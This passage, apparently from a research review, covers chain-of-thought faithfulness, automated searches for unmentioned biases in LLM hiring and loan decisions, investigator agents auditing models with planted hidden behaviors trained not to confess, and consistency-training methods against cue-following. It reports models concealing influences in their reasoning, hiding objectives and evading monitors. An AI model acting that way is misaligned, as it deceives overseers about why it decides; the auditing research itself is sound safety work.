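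Incoherent reasoning can suggest that a model followed a cue, even if the reader doesn't know which one. Balasubramanian and colleagues found many cases in which a model reasoned toward the right answer and then abruptly gave the other answer. In one, the model observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was closer. They propose treating such reversals as a warning sign. This seems worthwhile because a monitor could look for reversals without a list of features, but it would miss every case in which the biased reasoning was coherent.

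### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and many take its failure to mention a cue as proof that it is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any short written account must leave some of it out. An account can omit the cue and still describe steps that contributed to the answer.

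To test this, they took reasoning that omitted an influential hint and checked whether it affected the answer. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and up to 60% for one small Llama model. They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the clean question and reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the clean question and reasoning written without it)

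With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning moved the model toward the hinted answer even when the hint was no longer there. Part of the effect may be trivial, since a chain of thought often states its conclusion and the model can copy it. But the results are evidence against the view that the reasoning is always added after the decision and has no effect on the answer.

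Some evidence suggests that cues make a model's answer depend less on its stated reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) analyzed 100 examples and found that 58% of responses without a cue contained at least one step that was consequential for the answer, compared with 15% of responses with a cue. This is compatible with Zaman and Srivastava's results, because an answer can depend on the chain of thought as a whole without depending on any single step.

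Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each prompt and calculated the probability that at least one in a group of *k* would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 responses, which they take as a sign that the model's usual explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the probability rises with *k* even if mentions occur at random, and a rate of only 13.4% per response would be enough, since 1 − (1 − 0.134)^16 is about 90%. The curves stayed nearly flat for metadata tags and black squares, and Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would not produce such a difference. Random mentions would produce it if the rates per response for those two hints were low enough, because a rate of 0.1% gives only 1.6% after 16 responses. The model used to detect mentions also performed poorly,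 with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. Chua and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it lets people predict what the model will do on other inputs. By that standard, an argument for option B that disappears when the hint is removed is unfaithful, even if every step in it affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava ask whether the text matches the computation that produced a particular answer. They accept that counting how often models mention the hint is a useful measure of what models report.

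### Warnings about unknown influences

Zaman and Srivastava's objection is a good reason not to conclude that the stated reasoning played no part in the answer just because it doesn't mention a cue. The objection is little help to a developer who hopes the reasoning will reveal an unanticipated bias. In coherent biased reasoning, a cue may lead the model to a one-sided argument, which then leads it to the wrong answer. The reasoning would then be part of the real cause, but a reader still wouldn't learn about the cue.

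Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helps a reader detect that a response followed a cue. They used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor to score how far each response from eight models had been tailored to a preference. They calculated the probability that a response that followed the cue would score higher than one that did not, where 50% is chance. With the context, the answer and the reasoning, the monitor reached 71% to 73%. Removing the reasoning lowered this by only 1 to 2 points for cues in user messages, and by no measurable amount for cues in tool results. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning. Even these modest results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the instructions told the monitor what kind of influence to look for.

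A silent chain of thought is more reassuring when the verbalization rate is higher, that is, when the model mentions more of the features that change its answers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a feature changed an answer, and that the model never mentions the feature unless it did. Silence lowers that chance to about 7% if the model mentions 70% of such influences, but only to about 19% if it mentions 5% of them. Researchers can only measure the rate by choosing a feature and inserting it, so the rate is unknown for a feature that nobody has thought of. A mention is still a useful lead, but developers who want to find the unmentioned influences have to compare the answers themselves.

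## Searching for unlisted biases automatically

To find an influence that a model doesn't mention, a tester has to know which detail of the prompt to change. Several recent projects use another language model to choose these details, so developers don't have to list them. These searches have found biases that standard tests don't cover. They are still limited by the ideas the searching model generates, and there is little good evidence about how much they miss.

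### Proposing and testing concepts

Arcuschin and colleagues' search applies to tasks in which a model makes the same yes-or-no decision about many inputs, such as whether to interview each of a thousand applicants. It first sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. It then shows these 30 inputs to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which proposes features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. The paper calls these features *concepts*. At this point o3 sees the inputs but not the tested model's decisions about them.

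For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for making it more prominent in a text and one for removing it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to produce two versions of every input. Another model checks a sample of the pairs and discards the concept if too many differ in some other important way.

The tested model then decides on both versions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applications and the concept is the applicant's religion. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 910 applications. It approves 60 only when the applicant belongs to a minority religion, and 30 only when the applicant belongs to the majority one. These 90 are the *discordant pairs*, in which the two decisions differ. The effect is (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

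If religion had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur about 0.2% of the time by McNemar's test. With 100 concepts tested, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.05%, so this result would not be significant. The same proportions in 2,000 applications (120 to 60) would easily meet that threshold.

Testing starts with 200 inputs, and the number roughly doubles at each stage. A concept can pass early only if the evidence is very strong. After a quarter of the inputs, for example, the imbalance must be twice as many standard errors from zero as the final test requires. The search abandons a concept when its simulated chance of ever reaching significance is below 1%.

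A last filter removes any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses or in more than 30% of the discordant pairs. The remaining concepts changed the model's decisions, but the model seldom cited them as reasons.

### Findings in hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search for all three tasks on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 766 to 2,500 inputs per concept. The search produced 52 findings, with an average effect of 3.4 points. The whole project cost about $5,000 in model usage fees, or $97 per finding, which many outside auditors could afford.

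In hiring, the effects were roughly 3 to 5 points. Karvonen and Marks had found larger gaps with the same résumés, but Arcuschin and colleagues had the models reason before deciding, which tends to reduce such gaps.

The 3.7-point effect of religion on loans came from Claude Sonnet 4, which favored applicants from minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one version and as acceptable in the other. Its reasoning was similarly inconsistent when ethnicity varied. A janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. It called the same income strong and approved the loan when the application described him as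 African American.

A single pair is weak evidence of bias because the models chose their words partly at random. The imbalance across all the pairs is stronger evidence, and for ethnicity it was 6 points in favor of minority applicants.

The search also found influences that audits of race and gender would not cover, such as QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers. In two of Google's Gemma 3 models, loan approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when the application was written in formal language.

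Of the 52 effects, 35 (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This seems low, since all 52 had passed a much stricter test. It is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. For the religion effect, they report an interval from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while their p-value implies one from about 2.2 to 5.2. The 67% therefore probably understates how many of the effects are real.

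The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report are more likely to be slightly too high than too low, because a strict test favors effects that chance has made larger and rejects ones that chance has made smaller. They say the sizes should be read as lower bounds because strict tests suppress borderline results, but that suppression makes the number of biases a lower bound, not their sizes.

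### Biases that the search drops or misses

The filter for openly stated reasons suits the paper's aim of finding influences that people can't see by reading the reasoning, but it also hides some of the largest effects. In the hiring task, better English raised the rate of interview recommendations by 21.5 points. The search did not report this as a bias because the model cited English in 79% of its responses. A developer who wants to know about every undesirable influence also needs to read the discarded concepts.

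The filter also counts a factor as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background had affected the decision, this denial would help keep the bias off the list.

The search misses other biases by chance. The researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B. All five runs found a gender bias, four found the preferences for good English and formal writing, and only two found a preference for minority ethnicity. A single run would miss the ethnicity preference about 60% of the time. If the runs are independent, five runs would miss it about 8% of the time, so the search is worth repeating.

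Another experiment shows that a concept's absence from the results is weak evidence that it has no effect. For nine hiring concepts, the researchers had the editing model rewrite all the résumés three times, then measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B without the usual filters. The four concepts that earlier runs had flagged had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the five that had not been flagged, such as willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0 points.

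### The blind spots of the proposing model

None of this applies to a concept that o3 never proposes, and o3 is unlikely to propose a feature that appears in none of the 30 inputs it is given. A search that started from tidy patient messages, for example, would probably never test extra white space. If a feature appears in one input in a hundred, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including it. Choosing the inputs from different clusters helps if the feature is typical of a cluster, but not if it is scattered across them.

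The instructions narrow the search further by directing o3 to "high-level concepts" that might sway a malicious or biased human evaluator. This works well for finding prejudices that models share with people, but poorly for finding the effect of a stray black square or a doubled space, which most people would ignore. The instructions also mention protected attributes as an example of factors that should not matter, so the fact that the search "rediscovers" gender and race is weaker evidence of its power than it seems.

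The search also varies only one part of the prompt, and one concept at a time. In the hiring task, it varied the résumé and kept the job description the same, so it could not have revealed that a company description can bring back a racial gap, which Karvonen and Marks found by hand.

Some of these limits are easy to relax. A developer can change the instructions to ask about layout and spelling, or add concepts that people have proposed. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest refining the proposals over several rounds. Each change widens the range of proposals, but the results don't show what is still outside it.

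### Edits with side effects

The check for unintended differences removed 65% of the proposed concepts in hiring, compared with 20% in loans. Résumé length is a typical example of a concept it removed. The editing model could change a résumé's length only by adding or removing duties and achievements, so a preference for the longer version might just be a preference for the better candidate. The researchers tried three versions of this concept and had to drop them all, so it remains unknown whether these models favor long résumés as such.

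Some of the pairs that passed the check have similar problems. In the published example for Spanish, the edit added experience translating documents as well as the words "Fluent in Spanish". In the example for formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to relax and have a good time on vacation, while the formal one wants to take a much-needed vacation with family. A loan officer might find the second purpose more responsible regardless of the writing style.

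The follow-up experiment that pointed to an ethnic or cultural preference addresses only part of this. Arcuschin and colleagues added native-level Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had effects close to zero. However, none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models they tested did not include QwQ-32B, the model with the original bias.

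Even a clean edit does not show that an influence is improper. In a further test on the loan task, with Google's Gemma-2-9B, the researchers reported only one of 281 concepts as a hidden bias, a low ratio of loan to income. Its effect was 3.7 points, the same as religion's effect on Claude. (The reported p-value of 0.001 is above their threshold of 0.00018 for this test, so perhaps it should not have counted.) A bank would want a model to consider this ratio, so at most the model was at fault for not mentioning it.

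### Planted biases in the loan task

To estimate what the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues tested it on biases they had planted themselves. In the loan task, they secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve every applicant on one side of a concept, reject every applicant on the other, and never mention the concept in its reasoning. They did this for 20 concepts in both directions. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases (85%) and identified the direction of each one it found correctly. It missed the other six because the filter wrongly classified the concept as one the model had cited.

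The 85% is the relevant figure for coverage. The paper's overall accuracy of 92.5% also counts 40 cases in which the model stated its bias openly and the search correctly left it out.

The test was still easier than a realistic one. The researchers took all 20 concepts from the search's own earlier proposals, so the test barely measures whether the search can find features that o3 would not think of. The planted biases were also absolute rules, whereas the natural ones changed about 3 decisions in 100. The 85% therefore shows that the later stages can detect a strong bias once somebody has proposed it. A better estimate of coverage would require people who had not seen the proposals to choose the features, including some odd ones, and plant them at a realistic strength.

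### Reward models and model judges

Other searches look for biases in models that score answers, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning and *model judges*, which are language models that grade or compare answers. These models read the answer as part of their input, so the answer's length or style can be an undesirable feature.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases and then refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model, tended to favor answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. The spacing result is encouraging because a search for human-like prejudice would probably overlook such a low-level feature.

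A search can also start from the scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, and kept only those that held up when the answers were edited. Six possible biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration, for polished or prestigious language, and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. The researchers then trained three reward models to resist such features. All three improved on two benchmarks of reward-model bias, and their general ability stayed largely the same. This suggests that the method found at least some real biases, though 50 pairs is a small sample for finding rare ones.

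According to Arcuschin and colleagues, *BiasScope* (2026) starts with a short list of known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and has a teacher model write them into answers. It then analyzes the judge's mistakes to find related biases. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, presents this as an advance on earlier work that measured only predefined categories. That seems right, but a search that starts from known biases is more likely to find similar biases than entirely different ones.

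Researchers can also find new biases without automated searches. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured known biases in five good reward models and also discovered preferences for the style of particular language models and for the order of answers. It is therefore hard to tell how far automated searches succeed because of their method and how far because they examine models that few people had studied closely.

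A search that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding superficial features that predict which of two answers a dataset marks as better. On a benchmark for reward models, the method recovered known patterns, such as a link between an answer's length and whether it was marked as better, without being told to look for them. But in one of the benchmark's six parts, on following precise instructions, none of the method's 95 candidate features was significant. The researchers could not tell whether this part had no superficial patterns or had patterns that the method could not express.

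A search can cover every possibility only when the search space is very small. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives a reward model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the whole answer to a question, so no candidates need to be proposed. This revealed consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion two-token answers.

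### Investigator agents

Each of these methods tests one kind of decision or score. An *investigator agent* is a language model that talks freely with another model, follows up on anything odd and reports what it finds. In an open-ended investigation, it starts without knowing which behavior it will find or which feature of the prompt causes it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) gives agents a narrower job, training them to write prompts that bring out a behavior specified in advance, such as a particular false statement. The developer then has to name the behavior, but not the prompt feature that causes it.

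*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) provides the best measurements of how often open-ended investigation succeeds. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one per copy. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others depend on the prompt, such as a bias against AI regulation that shows only when the user discusses specific legislation. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

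The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could do | Behaviors found (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5 |
| Chat, and read reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Chat, and compare answers after altering the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3 |
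| Chat, and have a helper model write many openings for the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Chat, and have a helper model set up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Chat, and have a helper model write many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0 |

So an agent with ordinary chat access failed to find the bias almost two thirds of the time, even with ten guesses. The best tools used a helper model to produce many varied prompts. When a tool required the agent to write plain-text fragments itself, the agent never used it in two thirds of its runs. Varied prompts seem to matter more here than access to the model's internal workings.

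More evidence did not always help. The model with altered internal states often described faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Another planted behavior made the model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The reports from Petri described this pattern directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking one. Finding the right hypothesis is also the weak point of the search by Arcuschin and colleagues.

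Different tools miss different biases, which is a reason to combine them. The agent found the model that defers to mistaken users more often with Petri's reports (41 of 64 runs) than with chat alone (17). But it found the model that withholds information to protect animals less often with the reports (37 runs) than with chat alone (60).

In the planted behavior closest to an unanticipated prompt bias, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that doesn't think to claim that affiliation will see nothing unusual, and the agent that could only chat with the model rarely found the behavior. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

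This impressive result was possible because the special training had left traces of such users in the model. Much of the plain-text tool's success has a similar explanation. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about their behavior, but those models may simply have reproduced parts of the documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and been penalized for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A bias that arises by accident during ordinary training may leave no such traces.

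Human investigators have done better in at least one case. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this, and three of the teams detected the hidden objective. But this was only one model, and people cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

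It is unclear how far these rates apply to natural biases. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviors they studied came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than behaviors that emerge more diffusely. An agent that has to notice something odd in a conversation also seems poorly suited to detecting a 3-point difference in loan approvals, since each decision would look reasonable on its own. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

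## Training on one known cue to resist unknown ones

Even a good automated search will miss some biases. Training could still reduce them if a model that learns to resist one kind of cue also becomes less sensitive to others. Chua and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3.5 with their method, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), and other researchers have since developed variants. Resistance transfers to some new kinds of cue but hardly at all to others. BCT can also teach a model to stop mentioning cues that still influence it, which makes the remaining biases harder to notice.

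### The model's own answers as training data

In BCT, the developer first gives the model a question without a cue and saves its response, including the chain of thought. The developer then adds a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", picking the option at random. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model to give the saved response to the cued question.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*. For one training example, Imran and colleagues write the BCT loss in roughly this form:

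L_BCT(θ) = −log π_θ(y | cued prompt), with y sampled from π_θ₀( · | clean prompt)

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ₀ for the weights before training, and y for the saved response. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y after prompt x. If the saved response were a single letter and the model gave it a 25% probability on the cued prompt, the loss would be −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Raising that probability to 90% would reduce the loss to about 0.11. A longer response adds one such term per token, so the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the final answer.

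The developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Some of the saved responses will be wrong, and BCT trains the model to repeat them. These errors don't interfere with the training's purpose, which is to remove the effect of the cue, not to improve the model's knowledge. With four options and a randomly chosen cue, the saved answer matches the cue a quarter of the time, however accurate the model is. The cue therefore doesn't help predict the saved answer, and the model does best by ignoring it.

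Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is useful for questions that people cannot check. Chua and colleagues found that BCT reduced coherent biased reasoning, which human raters can easily miss, from 27.2% to 15.1% of responses on MMLU.

Choosing the suggested option at random matters because always suggesting a wrong one requires an answer key and gives the model a slight reason to avoid whatever the user suggests. If a model answers 90% of clean four-option questions correctly, its saved answer will match a wrong suggestion only about 3% of the time. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes training prompts in which the user always prefers an incorrect option. Its sycophancy tests also used only wrong suggestions, so they could not have revealed whether the model had learned to avoid suggestions.

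It also matters that the saved responses come from the model being trained. Irpan and colleagues compared BCT on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary fine-tuning on clean answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5. BCT raised the share of questions on which Gemini avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers instead lowered it to 81.4%, and reduced accuracy on clean MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

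BCT can only make a model behave as well with the cue as it does without it. For example, if a developer used Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring prompt as the clean version, perfect consistency training would still leave Mistral Small with the 2-point racial gap it showed on that prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could even make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only prompts whose clean version the model refused.

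### One trained cue and eight held-out biases

In the original experiment, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on one type of cue, a suggested answer. They used 10,000 cued prompts, half of which asked for a chain of thought, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions. The cued questions came from three collections and most of the test questions from four others, so the tests of transfer to new biases also used new questions.

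Further training can change a model's biases even when no prompt contains a cue. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control model on clean prompts with the same model's clean responses. They repeated each kind of training eight times and averaged the results. The table uses the same measures as the earlier table of the nine biases. Its last column divides the rate after BCT by the rate before training.

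| Bias | Before | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong few-shot | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Distractor fact | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Post hoc | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Wrong argument | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Option order | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
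| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

On the trained cue, the rate fell from 23 points to 3. On the held-out biases, it fell from 43 to 27 on average, the 37% reduction mentioned earlier. (The paper reports 43, but the rounded rates in the table average about 42.) The control accounts for 5 points of this 16-point drop, so the cued examples were responsible for about 11. With black squares, more than half of the improvement also appeared in the control.

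Four of the eight biases fell by more than half and the other four by about a quarter or less, so the average describes none of them well. This training would help considerably against an unanticipated cue that resembled the first group, but nobody could tell in advance which group a new cue would resemble. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern. The post hoc prompt and the wrong few-shot example both state that a certain option is correct, much as the trained cue does, yet their ratios were 0.74 and 0.29 respectively. "Are you sure?" names no option and pushes the model away from its first answer, but its ratio was 0.34.

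Shared attention heads like those Gupta and colleagues later found in small open models could explain some of the transfer, but they don't obviously explain why "Are you sure?" improved so much more than the post hoc prompt.

### Variety in the training cue

In training, the model saw the 64 paraphrases of the cue from GPT-4 in varying positions, plus a negated version. Training with only one version gave a ratio of 0.80 on held-out biases, instead of 0.63. The control, which was trained further without any cues, reached 0.88, so training with one version lowered the ratio by only 0.08 more than the control did, compared with 0.25 for the varied versions.

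This is one of the more useful results in the paper because developers can apply it easily. A model trained on one fixed sentence may learn to ignore only that sentence, while training on many versions is more likely to teach it something general about suggestions. But the experiment changed the wording and position together, so it does not show which change helped.

Reducing the share of training examples that contained a cue made less difference. With a cue in only 2,000 of 100,000 examples, the ratio was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the standard mixture in the same experiments. A developer could therefore add a small number of cued examples to a much larger training run. Training on answers without a chain of thought also worked fairly well, with a ratio of 0.70 on tests that asked for reasoning.

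### Copied arguments, option order and reworded questions

The wrong argument had the largest effect on GPT-3.5 before training, and BCT reduced that effect only from 67 points to 59. Chua and colleagues suggest that this cue works differently from the rest. Most other cues may draw the model toward an option and lead it to find reasons for that option afterward, whereas an argument supplies faulty reasoning steps that the model can copy. A model that has learned to discount "I think the answer is B" hasn't necessarily learned to check someone else's argument. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

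The bias from option order barely changed, and the control did just as well. This is probably because the prompt contains no cue text for the model to ignore.

BCT did not make answers more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. The average entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards. The control also reached 1.10 bits, so the small increase seems to come from further training in general, not from the cued examples.

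These last two failures may matter more than the average for unanticipated biases. Option order and question wording, like white space or a company description, favor no particular answer. Training on suggested answers had no measurable effect on bias from the two such features Chua and colleagues tested. Two features are too few to show that this training never helps with the others, but these results give no reason to expect that it will.

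### Matching activations

BCT compares what the model writes. Irpan and colleagues proposed *activation consistency training* (ACT), which compares the model's internal state instead. As a model reads a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and updates. ACT trains the model so that these numbers on the cued prompt stay close to those that the original model produced on the clean prompt:

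L_ACT(θ) = average over tokens t and layers l of ‖h_θ,t,l(cued prompt) − h_θ₀,t,l(clean prompt)‖²

h is the residual stream at one token after one layer, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The clean values stay fixed during training, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the cued prompt. The training data contains prompts but no responses.

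The idea for ACT came from activation patching. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts that contained a wrong suggestion. At every layer and token, they replaced the model's internal states with those from the clean prompt, which lacked the suggestion. The share of questions on which the model avoided the suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it only to 65%. ACT tries to build the same substitution into the weights, and raised the share to 64%.

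Training probably achieved less than full patching partly because it covered fewer tokens. Irpan, Turner and colleagues found that training on all tokens made the model's behavior diverge, so they restricted the loss to the longest ending shared by the prompts with and without the cue. Their post about the work gives the example "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" The clean prompt is "What is 2+2?", so ACT can compare the whole question. If the remark about the expert came after the question, the two prompts would share only the markers at the end.

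Across four Gemma models, the share of questions on which the model avoided a wrong suggestion rose by 11 to 15 percentage points with ACT and by 10 to 13 with BCT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and gained 3.2 points from BCT. Its 0.7-point gain from ACT was within the margin of error. The two methods seem to reach similar results through different internal changes. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the internal states on clean and cued prompts further apart, while ACT did little to reduce the BCT loss.

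These experiments used the same kind of cue, a user's suggestion, in training and testing, with new questions in the test. They show that both methods work on models newer than GPT-3.5, but provide no evidence about whether the methods work on unknown cues.

### Matching attention

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the same idea to attention. Their *attention consistency training* (AttCT) compares the weights that each attention head gives to earlier tokens, since a cue may work by drawing attention away from the question. For two sets of weights P and Q, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) is:

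JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P ÷ M)

Suppose that a head divides its attention between two tokens, 80% to 20% on the clean prompt and 40% to 60% on the cued one. The midpoint M is 60% to 40%, and the divergence is about 0.12 bits. It would be zero if the weights matched and one bit if the head had moved all its attention from one token to the other. The AttCT loss is the average over everything the method compares:

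L_AttCT(θ) = average over layers, heads and shared tokens of JSD(A_clean, A_cued)

where A is the set of attention weights at one token. The researchers tried six other ways of comparing attention and chose this one because it cannot grow without limit and gave the smoothest training. They also introduced a similar method for the *MLP* blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

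After AttCT training, five open models kept an average of 1.9% of their original biased reasoning rate on the paper's held-out set, compared with 4% after ACT and 78% after BCT. However, Gupta and colleagues found that this set used familiar cue wordings, so the result mostly shows how well each method removes a known cue. Their October 2026 comparison of four methods tests new cue types.

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, BCT was surprisingly weak even against a familiar cue. The rate for Gemma 3 4B fell only from 43.6 points to 41.8, and the rate for Qwen3-8B rose. In earlier work by Chua and colleagues, BCT had left only 14% of the bias on new questions, and Irpan and colleagues had found it about as good as ACT. Gautam and colleagues used 4,000 training prompts and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so their version of BCT may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

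A separate test gives a better idea of transfer. It measures how often a model agrees with users' views on subjects such as politics and philosophy. A rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The five models averaged 90% before training, 84% after AttCT and 80% after ACT, so these two methods left most of this broader agreement in place, though they had almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer. BCT lowered the average to 78%, mainly because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models fell by 1 to 5 points.

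Training against other problems had mixed effects on cue following. In one experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Gautam and colleagues applied BCT to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. This cut the bias from suggested answers by 58%, although the model had seen no such cues in training. But the training did not reduce jailbreaks themselves, which succeeded 49% of the time before and 51% after. The drop in bias is therefore hard to explain as transfer, and some other effect of the fine-tuning may be responsible.

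In another experiment, the researchers used BCT to keep the same model calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. The model became calmer, but its biased reasoning rate for wrong arguments rose by 14.4 points. They think the model had learned to engage politely with other people's claims when it should have pushed back.

Methods that match internal states also depend on where the undesirable feature appears. Because a token can only attend to earlier tokens, text inserted after the prompt, as the opening of the model's answer, does not change the prompt's states or attention weights. ACT and AttCT therefore have nothing to correct. Gautam and colleagues saw this limitation with inserted openings that led into a harmful answer. BCT eliminated the openings' effect in both models tested, while AttCT had little or no effect, and ACT helped one model slightly and made the other much worse.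 A feature that changes the whole text, such as its tone, causes a different problem, because the rewritten message may share too few tokens with the original for a comparison.

### Matching answer rates

Imran and colleagues proposed *rate matching consistency training* (RMCT), which compares only how often the model gives a certain answer. It samples many answers to the cued and the clean prompt and marks each answer 1 if it chooses the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. The average mark for a prompt is the rate p. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer to the cued prompt this reward:

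r = −(p_cued − p_clean) × (T − p_cued)

where T is the answer's own mark. Suppose that a model chooses the cued option in 40% of its answers to the cued prompt and 5% of its answers to the clean one. The difference is 0.35, so the rewards are:

- for an answer that chooses the cued option, −0.35 × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21
- for any other answer, −0.35 × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14

Training makes the model less likely to choose the cued option, moving the rate from 40% toward 5%. The rewards average zero, since 40% of −0.21 cancels 60% of +0.14. When the two rates match, every reward is zero. If the model overshot and chose the cued option only 2% of the time, the difference would become negative, and choosing that option would earn a positive reward of about 0.03. A plain penalty for agreeing with the user would lack this correction, so it would encourage contrary answers more than RMCT does.

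Like BCT, the method needs no answer key, because the mark depends only on whether the answer matches the cue. It also doesn't strictly need a clean prompt. A developer could sample answers with the options in several orders and move the rate for each order toward the average. This could extend consistency training to features that a tester cannot remove, such as option order or a writer's dialect. But the average might not be the right rate, and Imran and colleagues used a clean prompt in all their experiments.

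In preliminary tests, BCT required at least 2,000 training examples to reduce cue following significantly, while RMCT did so with 64 questions. But for each question, RMCT sampled 128 answers to the cued prompt and 128 to the clean one, about 16,400 answers in total.

### Transfer in GPT OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B

Imran and colleagues ran a better test of unknown cues than the experiments on ACT and AttCT. They trained GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 8B on only one cue, the wrong argument, which had been the hardest for GPT-3.5 to resist. They then tested six types of cue, five of them not used in training, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

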